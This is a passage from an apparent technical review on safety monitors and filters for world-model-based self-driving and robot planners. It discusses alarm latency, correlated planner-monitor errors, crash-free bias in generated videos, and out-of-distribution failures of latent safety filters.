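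The delay continues after the alarm, and *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, recommends measuring the time from the alert until a fallback, a stop or a human takeover takes effect. The response also has to help, and *RESCUE* (2026) argues, for robots, that researchers should judge a monitor together with the action its alarms trigger. For example, when a passenger asked the car to stop in Jev-AD, the constant-speed forecast often falsely predicted that the vehicle behind would come dangerously close. The car took 3.4 seconds to stop with that forecast and 1.8 seconds with the learned forecast, which allowed for the driver behind braking.

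### When the planner and the predictor are wrong together

SAFER's risk head detected almost every crash by other drivers but almost none by SAFER itself. This may be partly because the other drivers' crashes were in the risk head's training data. A more general cause is that the planner already uses the risk head to discard paths that look dangerous. If the risk head misses one dangerous path in twenty, the planner discards the other nineteen, so any dangerous path it still chooses is probably the one the risk head missed. An alarm based on the same risk head therefore adds almost nothing.

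The risk head is still useful inside the planner, where adding it cut collisions with pedestrians from 20.6 to 12.7 per 100 kilometres. Two seconds before impact, it also ranked SAFER's remaining crashes above safe driving with an AUROC of 0.89, even though the median predicted risk never reached 2%. No safe stretch reached 4%, so a much lower limit might catch more of the crashes, but Qu and colleagues give no detection rate for one.

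A monitor that reads WoTE's decoded map or runs a detector on Drive-WM's video would have the same problem, because it would rely on the same faulty forecast as the planner. This is the best argument for adding a radar or a separately trained predictor, even if the predictor is less accurate.

### Crashes that the forecast leaves out

Vista and GEM rarely predicted a crash, even half a second before it happened. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* attributes this to their training data, in which nearly every risky encounter ends safely because the human driver avoided a crash. In nearly two thirds of the scenes, the generated video showed no crash because the car left the path it had been given, for example by slowing down, or because the gap between the vehicles stopped closing. In other videos, the other road user swerved or vanished.

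A monitor could catch some of these errors by measuring the car's own motion in the video. If the plan is to keep speed but the video shows the car stopping, the forecast doesn't match the plan.

Accident footage corrects much of this optimism but causes a few more false alarms. It also improved the choice of path on 200 NAVSIM scenes in which only one of two plans succeeded. Choosing with Vista's videos gave a PDMS of 63.7, and choosing with the neutral model's gave 78.3. Always choosing the better plan would have given 95.9.

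Average accuracy can hide the problem, because most things on the road don't change within a second or two. SAFER's developers trained another small network to read facts from the predicted latent states. It was right about whether there would be a vehicle ahead in 94.8% of randomly chosen cases, but assuming that nothing would change was right in 95.0%. When a vehicle did appear or leave, the network was right only 49.3% of the time. It did better with traffic lights, correctly predicting the new state in 76.7% of the cases where the light changed.

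A model can also combine different possible futures into one prediction, as LCDrive's outcome tokens may. WoTE and Jev-AD each predict one future per path, so they cannot show that the van may either cut in or stay where it is.

### Robot safety filters in unfamiliar scenes

Robotics researchers have built filters that override plans instead of just ranking them. In a latent safety filter, a world model predicts the latent state that would follow the action the robot is about to take. A value network, trained on predicted futures, then estimates whether the robot could still avoid failure from that state. If not, the filter substitutes a safer action.

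*Risk-Triggered Search* (2026) uses a related method that starts a new search for a plan when the predicted risk is high. This raised the share of runs that reached the goal safely by 13 to 42 percentage points on navigation and jointed-arm tasks, but by only 2 to 4 points in two object-handling tests.

These filters depend on forecasts that can fail badly outside the training data. In an example from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), the world model predicts that a robot heading for a failure will suddenly be somewhere safe, so the filter lets the action through. Driving models also get worse in unfamiliar conditions. When Drive-WM's developers simulated a car half a metre off its usual line, VAD's collision rate rose from 0.22% to 1.59%. Training VAD on generated videos of such cases lowered the rate to 0.91%. The Drive-WM paper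 calls this near normal, but it is still four times the usual rate.

*When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes using the outcome check to adjust the filter. Software compares each predicted latent state with the one computed from the next observation. It uses recent errors to estimate a range of states the robot might be in, and the filter judges safety by the worst of them, so the robot becomes more cautious when its forecasts have been poor. For a car, this would work for gradual trouble such as heavy rain but do little against a van that swerves after ten minutes of predictable traffic.

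A filter also can't tell a safe state from an unsafe one if the world model gives both the same latent state. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that the filter then has to allow both or block both. Of the three designs the paper compares, the filter with a separate encoder trained only on safety labels refused the fewest safe actions, and its robot reached the most goals. This is another reason not to rely on the planner's own representation.

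### What a correct forecast leaves out

A correct forecast helps only if it affects the choice. In Jev-AD, the decision model receives the forecast consequences in words, along with an instruction to avoid dangerous actions whenever a safe one exists. In simulated merging, it followed the instruction in 98.7% of the decisions where a safe action existed. Only one of the twelve crashes came from choosing a dangerous action over a safe one, and a fixed rule in the code could have blocked that choice. In eight others, the car was trapped at the end of a slip road, and the forecast had labelled every action dangerous for several steps. An alarm at that point would be correct but too late, so it would have to come while the car still had room to stop.

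Like an occupancy grid, a forecast of the scene doesn't show which rule the planner applied. Suppose the car misreads a sign and turns into an empty street that is closed to traffic. All three checks pass, because the path overlaps nothing, the radar detects nothing in the street, and a second later the cameras confirm that it was empty. A map, a sign detector or a text trace could expose the mistake.

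The scores attached to a forecast explain more about the planner's choice than the predicted image does, but they don't give the full reason. In one SAFER scene, a pedestrian stood at the inner kerb of a left bend. The path that imitated the expert driver cut the corner, and the planner chose one that kept to the lane. The chosen path scored 19.8 points higher, with 8.8 from lower collision risk and 10.9 from higher expected reward. A developer can tell from these numbers that collision risk affected the choice, but not whether that risk came from the pedestrian or something else near the kerb.
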